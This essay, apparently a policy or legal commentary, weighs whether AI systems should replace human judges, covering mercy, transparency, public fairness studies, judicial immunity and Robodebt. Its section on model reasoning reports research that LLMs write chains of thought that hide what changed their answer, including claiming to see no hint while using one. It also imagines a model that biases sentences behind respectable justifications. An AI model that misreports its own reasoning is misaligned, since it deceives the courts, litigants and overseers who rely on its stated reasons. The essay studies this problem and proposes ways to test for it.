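Equity means departing from a general rule when it gives a bad result in an unusual case. The decorator who files a day late after a week in hospital is asking for equity. Mercy means reducing a punishment the offender deserves, for example because he is dying.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks judging needs a human being because a judge's moral and emotional response is part of the work. *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (Scottish Legal News) reports his argument from June 2026. He values AI for managing the huge files in fraud cases, but says it can't empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies".

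Emotional responses can also make decisions worse. A judge may warm to a likeable offender and dislike an awkward one, but it is unfair to give the likeable one a lighter sentence for the same crime.

Equity doesn't obviously require emotion. A judge has to notice when a rule gives the wrong result and know what the rule was for. Katz and Zamir's models were bad at balancing rules against justice, but that is a fault in those particular systems. People usually make exceptions for reasons, and a better machine could learn those reasons.

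*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. It also claims that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, presumably because a judge who could have been on trial can identify with the defendant.

An opponent can ask whether judges have reasons for showing mercy. If they do, such as the offender's old age or remorse, a machine could give the same reductions for the same reasons. If they don't, their mercy looks like favouritism. The best answer is probably that mercy is something a person does. A judge who is entitled to impose ten years and chooses eight gives up part of the punishment, while a program that deducts two years for remorse applies a set reduction. That difference seems real, even though the prisoner serves the same time.

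But someone other than the judge can show mercy. A president who can pardon offenders could still do so after a machine had sentenced them. Mercy is therefore a stronger reason to keep a person with the power to reduce punishments than to have people impose them.

### A person who stands behind the decision

Meliniotis, who writes about construction disputes, expects machines to become more accurate than many human decision-makers, and says objections based on their present errors will be short-lived. He objects instead that adjudication is a practice of responsible human judgment. He draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, which means seeing what matters in a messy case and committing to a view despite uncertainty. He also draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that judges must be able to say in good faith that a ruling is their best judgment of what justice requires.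 Meliniotis thinks a machine cannot say this in good faith because it believes nothing it prints.

He insists only that a human author own the decision and answer for it, and that the courts be able to supervise the process rather than merely approve the output. He doesn't claim that human judges are always wise or sincere. A judge who makes up reasons afterwards is a poor judge but still owns the decision and answers for it. Human decision-makers need not give reasons in every case, since English law lets parties agree to an arbitrator's award without any.

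Meliniotis's own example of automation in England is hard to reconcile with this condition. If the café owner admits the €1,800 debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm in the equivalent English online service sets the instalments. A dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. No human is the author of the first order, so either the order is illegitimate or, for some matters, it is enough that the parties can ask for a human decision. The second answer seems more sensible, and it means Meliniotis's condition can't apply to every binding order.

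It is also unclear how much a person has to do to become the author of a decision. Meliniotis says somebody must adopt and own a machine's output before the state enforces it, which suggests a signature might be enough. But he also warns that a judge who relies on AI for summaries and drafts becomes a mere publisher. If ownership requires a judge to work through the dispute independently, some overworked judges who sign their assistants' drafts don't own their decisions either.

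### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

If a fair judgment needs a human mind, perhaps people should have a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of this right. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a justification for the right and found none that worked. The paper is mainly about decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those on welfare, bail and parole.

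He takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.

Huq argues that the law entitles people to a process with an acceptable rate of error, not to a correct decision in every case. Machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. One study of domestic violence cases estimated that following a machine's forecasts could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. A machine's errors may fall unfairly on one racial group, but Huq points out that human errors can do the same.

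People may value taking part in a hearing even when doing so can't change the result. Huq replies that courtroom procedure can baffle a defendant as much as an algorithm does. A human hearing can also be humiliating, since a powerful stranger discusses your failings in public and may dislike you. He suspects that people prefer a human judge partly as a matter of taste, and that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary.

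Huq admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the claim that the state's authority depends on citizens' personal participation, and says only that he doesn't find it compelling. Meliniotis takes a similar claim from Habermas, so Huq's article does little to refute it.

Taylor had information that the machine lacked. But Huq argues that human review can create more errors than it removes, partly because people with bad claims will also ask for it. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. If a reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong refusals but also overturns 95 of the 950 correct ones, the number of errors rises from 50 to 105.

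Huq has some evidence for this. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges back much of their discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Studies also found that probation officers' changes to risk scores made the predictions less accurate.

But not all errors are equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone housing is three times as bad as wrongly granting it, the reviewer in the example reduces the total harm from 150 units to 125. Huq's argument is therefore weakest where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as when a court may convict an innocent person.

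Huq also says that new facts often don't matter under a fixed rule. If the speed limit is 50 mph, for example, it doesn't matter whether driving at 60 was reasonable. This doesn't address Taylor's case, because the check flagged her by mistake and she wasn't asking for an exception. His better argument is that officials should fix a faulty system for everybody rather than correct its mistakes one appeal at a time. But they could do both, and an appeal may be how they learn of the fault.

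Governments often act without giving reasons, as when a court refuses to hear an appeal. Huq adds that people supply the reasons for a machine's decisions earlier, when they choose its aims and data.

**Treatment as an individual.** Suppose a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would have made the same guess. Punishment based on statistical evidence like the owner's can't deter crime, because people would face it whatever they did. Huq accepts this point but replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the defendant's, and that machines can use individual evidence too. The first reply is weak, because a defendant who faces punishment whatever he did has a complaint of his own.

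Human decisions may slow the growth of state power and leave room for the law to develop. Huq thinks these social benefits could justify keeping people in particular posts. They don't support an individual right to a human decision, because the effect of that right would depend on who happened to use it.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail for later work. Officials would audit the system as a whole instead of reviewing each result.

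This gives little support to replacing judges with machines, because Huq would allow machine decisions only where there are enough data and something measurable to predict. He excludes decisions with an ethical element, which include much of what courts decide, and in 2020 he saw no prospect of machines handling them in the foreseeable future. The case for this exclusion is weaker now that LLMs readily answer ethical questions, but nobody has shown that they answer them well enough to judge court cases.

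### Better decisions, whoever makes them

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defends Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He argues that people should get the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, and that they may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He points to eBay's automated system for resolving disputes, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because frequent customers are more likely both to have a dispute and to return.

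A right to a better decision also requires some way to tell which decision is better. Officials can check a refused benefit against the applicant's records, but people may disagree about a sentence or a finding of negligence even when they have all the facts. Coglianese, like Huq, makes an exception for fundamental value choices.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to defending machines by listing human failings. They say this defense overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

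Volokh thinks that equal outputs deserve equal treatment. Meliniotis calls people who hold this view functionalists, and they would answer that any such considerations must show up in the output.

Two judges could issue identical judgments even if one read the file and the other tossed a coin and told a clerk to write the reasons. The loser in the second court would still have a grievance. A functionalist can explain this, because the coin might have landed the other way. A coin can't match a good judge across all the cases that might come before it, including versions of the same case with different facts, and a machine has to do so to count as equal.

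The reply is convincing for decisions where people only want the correct answer, such as a medical diagnosis. It fails for an apology. If somebody sets a program to apologise automatically to everyone they offend, the messages may be well worded, but nobody has apologised. An order to pay an unpaid invoice is like a diagnosis, but a criminal sentence is partly like an apology, because it expresses a community's condemnation, which has to come from someone.

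### A parking fine and a life sentence

Better technology could meet some of these objections. A machine that really reasoned from legal rules would satisfy Afrouzi, and one that recognised when a rule gave the wrong result could provide equity. Huq's limits also change as machines improve. The objections based on role-reversibility, mercy as a personal act and the demand for a human author would remain however accurate machines became. Better technology might also meet the demand for understanding, but nobody knows whether a machine could understand a litigant.

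For a €60 parking fine, a camera records how long the car stayed and a rule fixes the sum. Afrouzi allows traffic lights and breathalysers because the law makes the demand and the device is only part of it. A camera that triggers a fixed fine is probably similar. If the driver objects that the car in the photograph belongs to someone else, Afrouzi would presumably not let a machine rule on the objection, since he also condemns automated payment orders. But a driver who gets a correct answer from a machine within a minute has lost very little. Hardly anyone needs the community's condemnation, or a judge subject to the same parking rules, to settle whose car it was. If the driver overstayed because of a heart attack, the council can let a person cancel the fine.

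A life sentence is different. Suppose a court has to choose between life and 20 years for murder, and everybody agrees which sentences are wrong. Suppose also that judges wrongly impose life in 3% of cases and a machine does so in 1%. Over 1,000 cases, 20 more people would wrongly spend their lives in prison if the court kept its judges.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably still keep them, because they defend human judgment even against machines that are better in every practical respect. But they would have to say whether this protects a right of the defendants or of the community. Many defendants would gladly give up such a right for the safer machine. If the right belongs to the community instead, those 20 people suffer for a principle that benefits everyone else.

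The community should not be able to lock up one of its members for life unless another member has decided that this is right. But that principle doesn't require it to accept the extra mistakes judges make. A court could require a judge to confirm every life sentence the machine chooses. The judge could reduce the sentence, but could not impose life where the machine had chosen 20 years. Some murderers would then get less than they deserve, but no judge could add to the number of people wrongly serving life.

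## Can people see, understand and trust a machine court?

A prisoner may believe that a machine makes fewer mistakes than a judge and still want to know how it chose his sentence. The case against all-machine courts partly assumes that nobody can see how they decide. The public can see a court's work by watching the proceeding, the parties by following the reasons for the result, and outsiders by inspecting how the decision-maker works. Human courts let people watch and usually give reasons, but nobody can inspect how a judge's mind works. A machine court would be harder to watch but easier to inspect, and it is unclear how far anyone could trust its reasons.

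### Justice that people can watch

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham called publicity "the very soul of justice" and argued that it puts the judge himself on trial. A judge who knows people are watching has a reason to pay attention, hear both sides and be civil to witnesses. *Why a Human Court?* points out that several human rights treaties list a public hearing among the elements of a fair trial.

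Bentham's argument for open courts applies to the people who write a machine's instructions and decide which version to install, because they would probably take more care if a journalist could read their test results. It doesn't apply to the machine itself, which will behave the same whether the public gallery is full or empty.

The best-known statement of open justice comes from a 1924 English case about a member of court staff. Magistrates in Sussex had convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after a collision. Their clerk belonged to the law firm acting against the motorcyclist in a claim over the same collision, and he left the courtroom with the magistrates when they went to consider their verdict. They didn't consult him, and he said nothing about the case. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, quashed the conviction anyway, because justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be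 seen to be done".

The magistrates may well have been right about the driving, but they still failed Hewart's test. A machine court could fail it too, even if it decided every case correctly. If a tax authority sued a shopkeeper in a court whose model the finance ministry had trained, the shopkeeper would have much the same complaint as the motorcyclist, even if nobody at the ministry had heard of the case.

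If a machine decides the café case from documents in a few seconds, the public has nothing to watch. The court could instead hold a hearing and stream it, so that spectators could hear the decorator, the owner and the machine's questions, and then the order. They wouldn't see the machine weigh the evidence, but they can't see a judge do that either. The public would probably lose most in criminal trials, where victims and neighbours come partly to see another person take the crime seriously.

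### Code that anyone can test and a formula that nobody may read

A machine court could publish its code, its instructions, a log of every update and the results of its tests. Human courts have no equivalent. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a Black one, because the judge would notice. If a machine court gave outsiders access, a newspaper could run that test on it thousands of times in a week.

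But disclosure would fix only secrecy, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from opacity. A system is secret if its owner won't disclose how it works, and opaque if even its designers can't follow how it gets from the facts to the result. Anyone can follow a flowchart of twelve yes-or-no questions once the court publishes it. An LLM consists of billions of numbers, and a defendant who received all of them still wouldn't understand how it reached its result.

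Secrecy was the problem in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison after considering his risk score from a program called COMPAS. ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* explains that the program estimated his risk of reoffending from an interview and his criminal history. Its maker treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how much each answer counted. The Wisconsin court held that the judge's use of the score didn't violate Loomis's right to due process, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

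The Wisconsin court reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

Neither answer is very satisfying. Checking the information would catch a wrong date of birth, but it wouldn't let Loomis argue that the program gave his age too much weight, and lawyers routinely make that kind of argument about judges' reasons. Warning judges that the formula is secret doesn't help them decide whether to believe the score. A court can avoid these problems by refusing to buy a system whose formula it can't publish.

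Outsiders can partly test a secret system from its results. ProPublica found the racial gap in COMPAS scores without seeing the formula, by comparing the scores of thousands of defendants with what they did later. A single defendant has only one score and can't do this.

Who can see a court's workings also matters. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue that "transparency" means quite different things in the courts of China and of common law countries such as the United States. China's FaXin system reportedly records judges' steps for their supervisors, which makes a court highly visible to the people who run it without making it more visible to the people it judges.

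### Does a model's reasoning explain its answer?

Most litigants will read a machine court's judgment but never its code, and LLMs write fluent judgments. Posner doubts that these reveal much about why the model decided as it did. In the April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago reported, he listed this among the main obstacles to replacing judges. He said a model produces plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations".

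Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Researchers can check to some extent whether the chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a common test, in which researchers add something irrelevant to a question, such as a remark that an authority figure favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its chain never mentions the remark, the chain has left out something that changed the answer.

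The reasoning a model writes out often doesn't show how it reached its answer. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, models that receive a hint often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. Some also correct a mistake without saying so, which leaves the error in the written steps but not in the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but demonstrably used one.

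Court files contain many hints, because every litigant tells the court how to decide. In the café case, a model might change sides after reading that the decorator belongs to a respected trade association, then explain its decision by the damp without mentioning the association.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence that a model's chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to get the answer. At other times the chain is "performative": the model goes on writing long after it has settled on a result. A model probably needs the steps to calculate interest on several late invoices, but it may not need them to decide which of two people sounds more believable. In that case, the written reasons could play little part in its decision.

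*Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, so it gives little indication of how often a model would leave the real cause of its decision out of a 20-page judgment.

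### Does an appeal court need the real reason?

Human judges may not know their own reasons either. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argued that the facts push a judge towards a conclusion, and the emerging conclusion changes how the judge sees the facts. A judge who starts to believe the decorator may find that the wall in the photographs looks damper than before. By the end, a close case feels easy, and the judge sincerely describes it that way.

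In *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* (2026), Simon argues that the main style of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. He also notes that machine learning builds on human performance. Models trained to write judgments from American judicial opinions may therefore learn to overstate their case as well.

Appeal courts mostly accept this. They read the judgment and the record, and don't normally question judges about their motives. If the law required the café owner to pay, the order stands regardless of what the judge was thinking.

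Sound reasons are enough only when the law gives one right answer, because a higher court can then check the answer for itself. Suppose the law allows a range of sentences for burglary, and a model gives burglars with foreign names four years and others three, with a respectable justification each time. Each judgment could survive an appeal, since both sentences are within the range, and the real cause of the difference would show only when somebody compared the cases. Hewart had a similar worry when he asked what might have influenced the magistrates, whether or not their verdict was sound.

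Lawyers also use a judgment's reasons to predict how later cases will be decided. If a judgment gives the damp wall as the decisive fact, decorators will start photographing walls. The photographs won't help them if the model's decision actually depended on who had the longer contract.

A machine court could at least check for such a mismatch. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train LLMs to be consistent with themselves, describes a way to test a model's stated reason by changing the facts cited as decisive. If the stated reason for ruling for the decorator was the damp, the court could remove the evidence of damp from the file and run the case again. The result should change if the damp was decisive.

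The test can miss a cause that nobody thought to vary, such as the trade association. It can also miss one when the model had a second ground that was enough by itself to produce the same result. But nobody can run the test on a judge at all. *Position* adds that developers could use such tests in training to make the written reasoning more faithful. If that works, a machine's reasons could become easier to verify than a judge's.

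### What the public thinks of a machine judge

People may find a court unfair no matter how much it publishes. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge from Washington, D.C., told ABA Journal that public acceptance is currently the biggest obstacle to AI judges. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) summarises a German survey of 71 uses of AI, in which people saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and of limited benefit to society. Public acceptance alone can't settle whether machines should judge, but it matters because people are less likely to obey courts they consider unfair.

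Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured the problem with two experiments on Americans. Each participant read a short story about a decision against a man called John Smith. In the first experiment, he was denied a $2,500 refund for a camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could trace the decision through a flowchart. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

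| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Effect of an algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Effect of a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Effect of a traceable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People saw some value in a hearing before an algorithm. In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and a traceable decision was rated about as highly as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", and it could help where the human alternative is a rushed decision on paper. But the same improvements raised the ratings of human judges by about as much, so a human court that offered both would still be rated higher.

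The gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. The difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether people mind a machine more when the stakes are higher.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to people's preference for the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that can't be verified from the data. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the gap could close as people see machines decide well. Participants had read that the human and the algorithm were both highly competent, but apparently many didn't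 believe this about the algorithm.

An LLM can't provide an accurate flowchart of how it works, but it can write a letter giving reasons. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested such letters on 4,250 Germans. The cases came from public administration rather than the courts: a refugee's request for a transfer, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Each letter carried either an official's signature or a notice that the decision was fully automated.

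Automated decisions scored at least 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones. When the letter explained the result in the particular case, for example that the chosen daycare centres were full, the gap fell to about 0.2 points.

In the same experiment, even a sentence saying only that the decision followed the applicable regulations made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. The participants also couldn't check whether the individual reasons were true. An LLM can produce a personal and plausible explanation for almost any result, so a court could win people's confidence with reasons that had nothing to do with its decisions.

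Adding a person has a similar effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. The fairness gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but saw little difference between human judges and a human working with AI.

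*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), however, cites a study in which people trusted AI-assisted judges less than judges who relied on their expertise alone. The studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. Someone can think a procedure is fair and still trust the judge less for needing help.

Attitudes also vary with race. An earlier summary of the 2026 experiments, the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), reported a significantly smaller gap among Black participants than among white ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes another American study, in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did. People who expect less from human judges may see less to lose in replacing those judges with machines. That would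 also explain why human review closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals.

### What judges think

Judges seem to value the hearing more than the public did in these experiments. In 2025, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court (*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*). Some spoke of the catharsis of a trial, which lets the loser say, "I had a fair hearing. I understand why I lost." One suggested that people might insist on a human decision about taking children from their families even if AI would decide better. The discussions also raised a fear that confidence would suffer if the public suspected judges of "rubber-stamping a machine's answer".

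Others were more open to machines. One judge thought that human involvement was a drawback in most sentencing for minor offences, because each judge's preferences affect the result. Another said that a judge who searches a file often already has an answer in mind, whereas the AI "doesn't know what you think the answer is". That is true only if the judge's question doesn't reveal the expected answer.

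Twelve judges are too few to represent the profession, and only one of them sat in the County Court, which hears most ordinary civil claims. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* also mentions a representative survey in Portugal, where judges were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks. Judges have an obvious interest in preferring AI that helps them to AI that replaces them. But they have also seen many people lose in court, which most people who answer surveys have not.

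### Reading about John Smith and losing your own case

Around a fifth of the participants in the John Smith experiments couldn't correctly recall, a few minutes later, whether he had had a hearing. Someone who had argued for their own liberty in court would remember. The experiments may therefore understate the value of a hearing, and the finding that voice explains only 2% of the gap is weak evidence about the catharsis that the judges described.

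Someone who has actually lost a case also knows things that a reader doesn't. A reader doesn't know whether John's camera was really smudged, so a tidy explanation may be reassuring. But if the machine's letter says the café wall was damp and the owner saw that it was dry, a detailed explanation could make the order more infuriating.

The stories also leave out how long litigants wait for a decision. A litigant might resent a machine's decision and still prefer it to a judge's decision that arrives a year later. People can choose a decision-maker whose decisions they rate lower. In a 2024 experiment on dividing earnings, participants preferred to let an algorithm decide but were less satisfied with its decisions and found them less fair than a human's, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*.

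We can't tell from half a point on a seven-point scale whether people would pay what they owe, appeal or ignore the order. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few participants can have had a long conversation with a machine.

A court could find out more by randomly assigning willing litigants to a human or a machine and following the losers for a year. Some of the British judges liked the idea of a randomised trial comparing how often people appealed against decisions made with and without AI assistance, though one objection was that it would take "500 years to generate enough data". A trial using small claims would be quicker. One of the judges put the number of small money claims at 1.5 million a year, and although most never reach a judge, those that do would supply plenty of losing litigants.

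## Who answers for a machine's judgment?

If a machine wrongly orders the café owner to pay €1,800, the owner will want the order reversed and will probably want somebody to answer for it. When a human judge makes a bad decision, the loser can appeal. The judge usually has to publish reasons, which lawyers and journalists can criticize. The judge has also sworn an oath to be impartial. A disciplinary body can reprimand a judge who misbehaves, and a judge can lose the job for serious misconduct.

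The table applies each of these to the machine and to the people around it.

| | The machine | Its maker | The ministry that bought it | A judge who signed its draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal | A higher court can overturn its ruling | Not directly | Not directly | A higher court can overturn the ruling |
| Published reasons | Can write them, but they may not explain the result | Can publish its tests and training methods | Can publish why it chose the system | Can adopt the machine's reasons or write new ones |
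| Oath | Can only print the words | Staff could swear one | Ministers may swear one, but not as judges | Has already sworn one |
| Discipline | Engineers can correct it, but nobody can punish it | Fines and contract penalties | Officials can face sanctions | Reprimand or suspension |
| Removal | Easy | The court can end the contract | Parliament or voters can remove the minister | Difficult, to protect independence |

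Appeal carries over best to machine judgments, because a higher court can correct a ruling without deciding who was at fault. But the higher court may not know that AI was used. In February 2026 a federal appeals court reviewed a decision on Texas election law by a judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a case of that kind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking* (2026) shows that the court repeated a senator's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment, but couldn't tell whether this was the case the judge had meant.

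An oath of impartiality is harder to transfer to a machine. A model may turn out to be more impartial than many people who have sworn to be. That would make it reliable but not accountable, because it has nothing to lose if it fails.

Discipline is meant both to prevent a repeat and to hold someone to blame. Engineers may prevent repeats better than a disciplinary body, since a reprimanded judge can make the same mistake again. But only a person can be blamed, and at present that is usually the judge who signs the order. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, said the ruling put judges on notice that they can face discipline for signing AI-generated work without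 checking it.

### Suing a judge who let AI decide

The café owner still can't sue the judge for the €1,800. American judges have absolute immunity from damages claims over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. *Embattled ex-judge beats lawsuit by woman jailed over ‘daddy issues’* (Manins, 2026) describes how Shermela Williams, a former Georgia judge, temporarily jailed a young woman to address her "daddy issues". A federal judge called the conduct "unbecoming" but held that the woman couldn't sue. Immunity from damages is no defence in a misconduct hearing, and Williams had faced one the year before.

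The usual justification for judicial immunity is that a judge who feared lawsuits might favour whichever party was more likely to sue. Immunity doesn't cover non-judicial acts, and in 2025 a federal magistrate judge declined to extend it to criminal charges, according to All Rise News' *Judges don't have Trump-like criminal immunity, court finds*.

*Phillips v. Parlade* raised the question whether a judge keeps this immunity after handing an entire decision to AI. Mari Parlade, a Nevada family court judge, had denied five motions that T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, filed in his own divorce. Yona's *No Can Sue* explains that Parlade called them frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said he had included the heading, but not in capital letters. He inferred that a machine had missed it and that Parlade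 had never looked.

That is weak evidence, since a hurried clerk could also miss a heading. Berman (2026) notes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* that no fact in the federal decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. Phillips was also an unpromising plaintiff for the test case. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was at least his tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with the state courts, and none had succeeded.

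Phillips argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" wasn't a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates everything acts without any jurisdiction. Either point would have defeated immunity. Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both on 12 August 2026, without having to decide what had happened. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so Phillips can't file it again.

To decide whether an act is judicial, the court asks whether judges normally perform such acts, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before that judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case easily meets this test. None of these questions concerns how the judge reached the ruling, so it made no difference whether AI had generated all the reasoning. Phillips also cited no authority for the claim about jurisdiction.

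In *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity, Court Rules* (Reason, 2026), Volokh stresses that the result would be the same even if every allegation were true. A litigant in this position can still appeal within the state courts, ask a higher court for a writ of mandamus (an order requiring a judge to perform a legal duty), or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings.

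This is one trial court's ruling against a litigant who offered little legal support, and other courts may disagree. But the reasoning could help people who want judges to answer for machine-written judgments. If a ruling is still the judge's own act even when AI wrote all of it, a judge facing discipline can't use the AI's authorship as a defense.

### Could the maker or the state pay?

If no judge signs, the owner could claim only against the company that made the machine or the state that used it. It is unclear whether an AI company owes damages for what its model writes in a legal dispute. In one New York case, a lawyer sued after court officials referred her for discipline over AI-generated errors in a brief. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that the judge found the officials immune and declined to hear her state-law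 product liability claims against OpenAI. American common law also extends immunity to others who are integral to the judicial process, including some who don't work for the government. A company whose model decided cases would surely claim that immunity.

Making the company pay for every wrong judgment could also give it a reason to build a biased model. A landlord with 5,000 flats is much more likely to sue than a tenant, so the company could save money by building a model that favours landlords. Judges' immunity from lawsuits is supposed to prevent the same kind of bias.

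The state could instead use a public fund to compensate anyone who lost money because of a fault in the machine. The risk of being sued doesn't influence a machine, so compensation wouldn't affect its impartiality, provided the people who adjust the model didn't have to pay.

### Brazil makes the judge responsible

Brazil's rules hold the judge responsible. *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), issued by the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the country's courts, allows judges to take out private subscriptions to LLMs if their court has no tailored tool. They must complete training first. A judge who uses such a subscription remains fully responsible ("integralmente responsável") for the decision and the information in it.

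The resolution uses the same words about full responsibility in its rules for LLMs that judges pay for themselves and for those that courts buy under contract. A judge who signs a ruling that cites an invented precedent is therefore responsible whether the judge or the court paid for the software. Briggs draws too strong a contrast in describing this as a dual system, in which judges bear no equivalent liability when they use court-approved tools.

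It is less clear how a litigant would enforce this. Judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped write it, although the court's internal system must record its use. An auditor could find the record, but the losing party may never suspect that AI was used.

A single judge also has little control over a system that other people chose, trained and updated. If a drafting tool put a false citation into one ruling in a hundred, a judge with the average Brazilian workload would see about two such errors a month. Holding the judge responsible for each one shows the public who is accountable and may make the judge more careful, but only the court or the supplier can fix the tool. The resolution does require courts to audit high-risk systems regularly and to correct, suspend or withdraw any that prove discriminatory.

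### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sought to recover welfare payments, made faulty automated decisions for more than four years, although officials, ministers, tribunals and watchdogs all had some power to intervene. It was an administrative scheme, not a court, and it used simple arithmetic rather than anything like an LLM.

The scheme looked for people who had earned more than they had told the welfare agency. The Law Society Journal describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the fortnightly figure with what the person had declared. This method, called income averaging, failed for people with uneven incomes because their entitlement to benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight.

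Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and went on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The system would spread the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and find A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student would then get a demand to repay benefits they had been entitled to.

The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that these debt notices went out without human oversight. Recipients had to show that they didn't owe the money, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. Some couldn't respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

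Estimates of the damage differ, partly because some measure what the government demanded and others what it collected. Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each.

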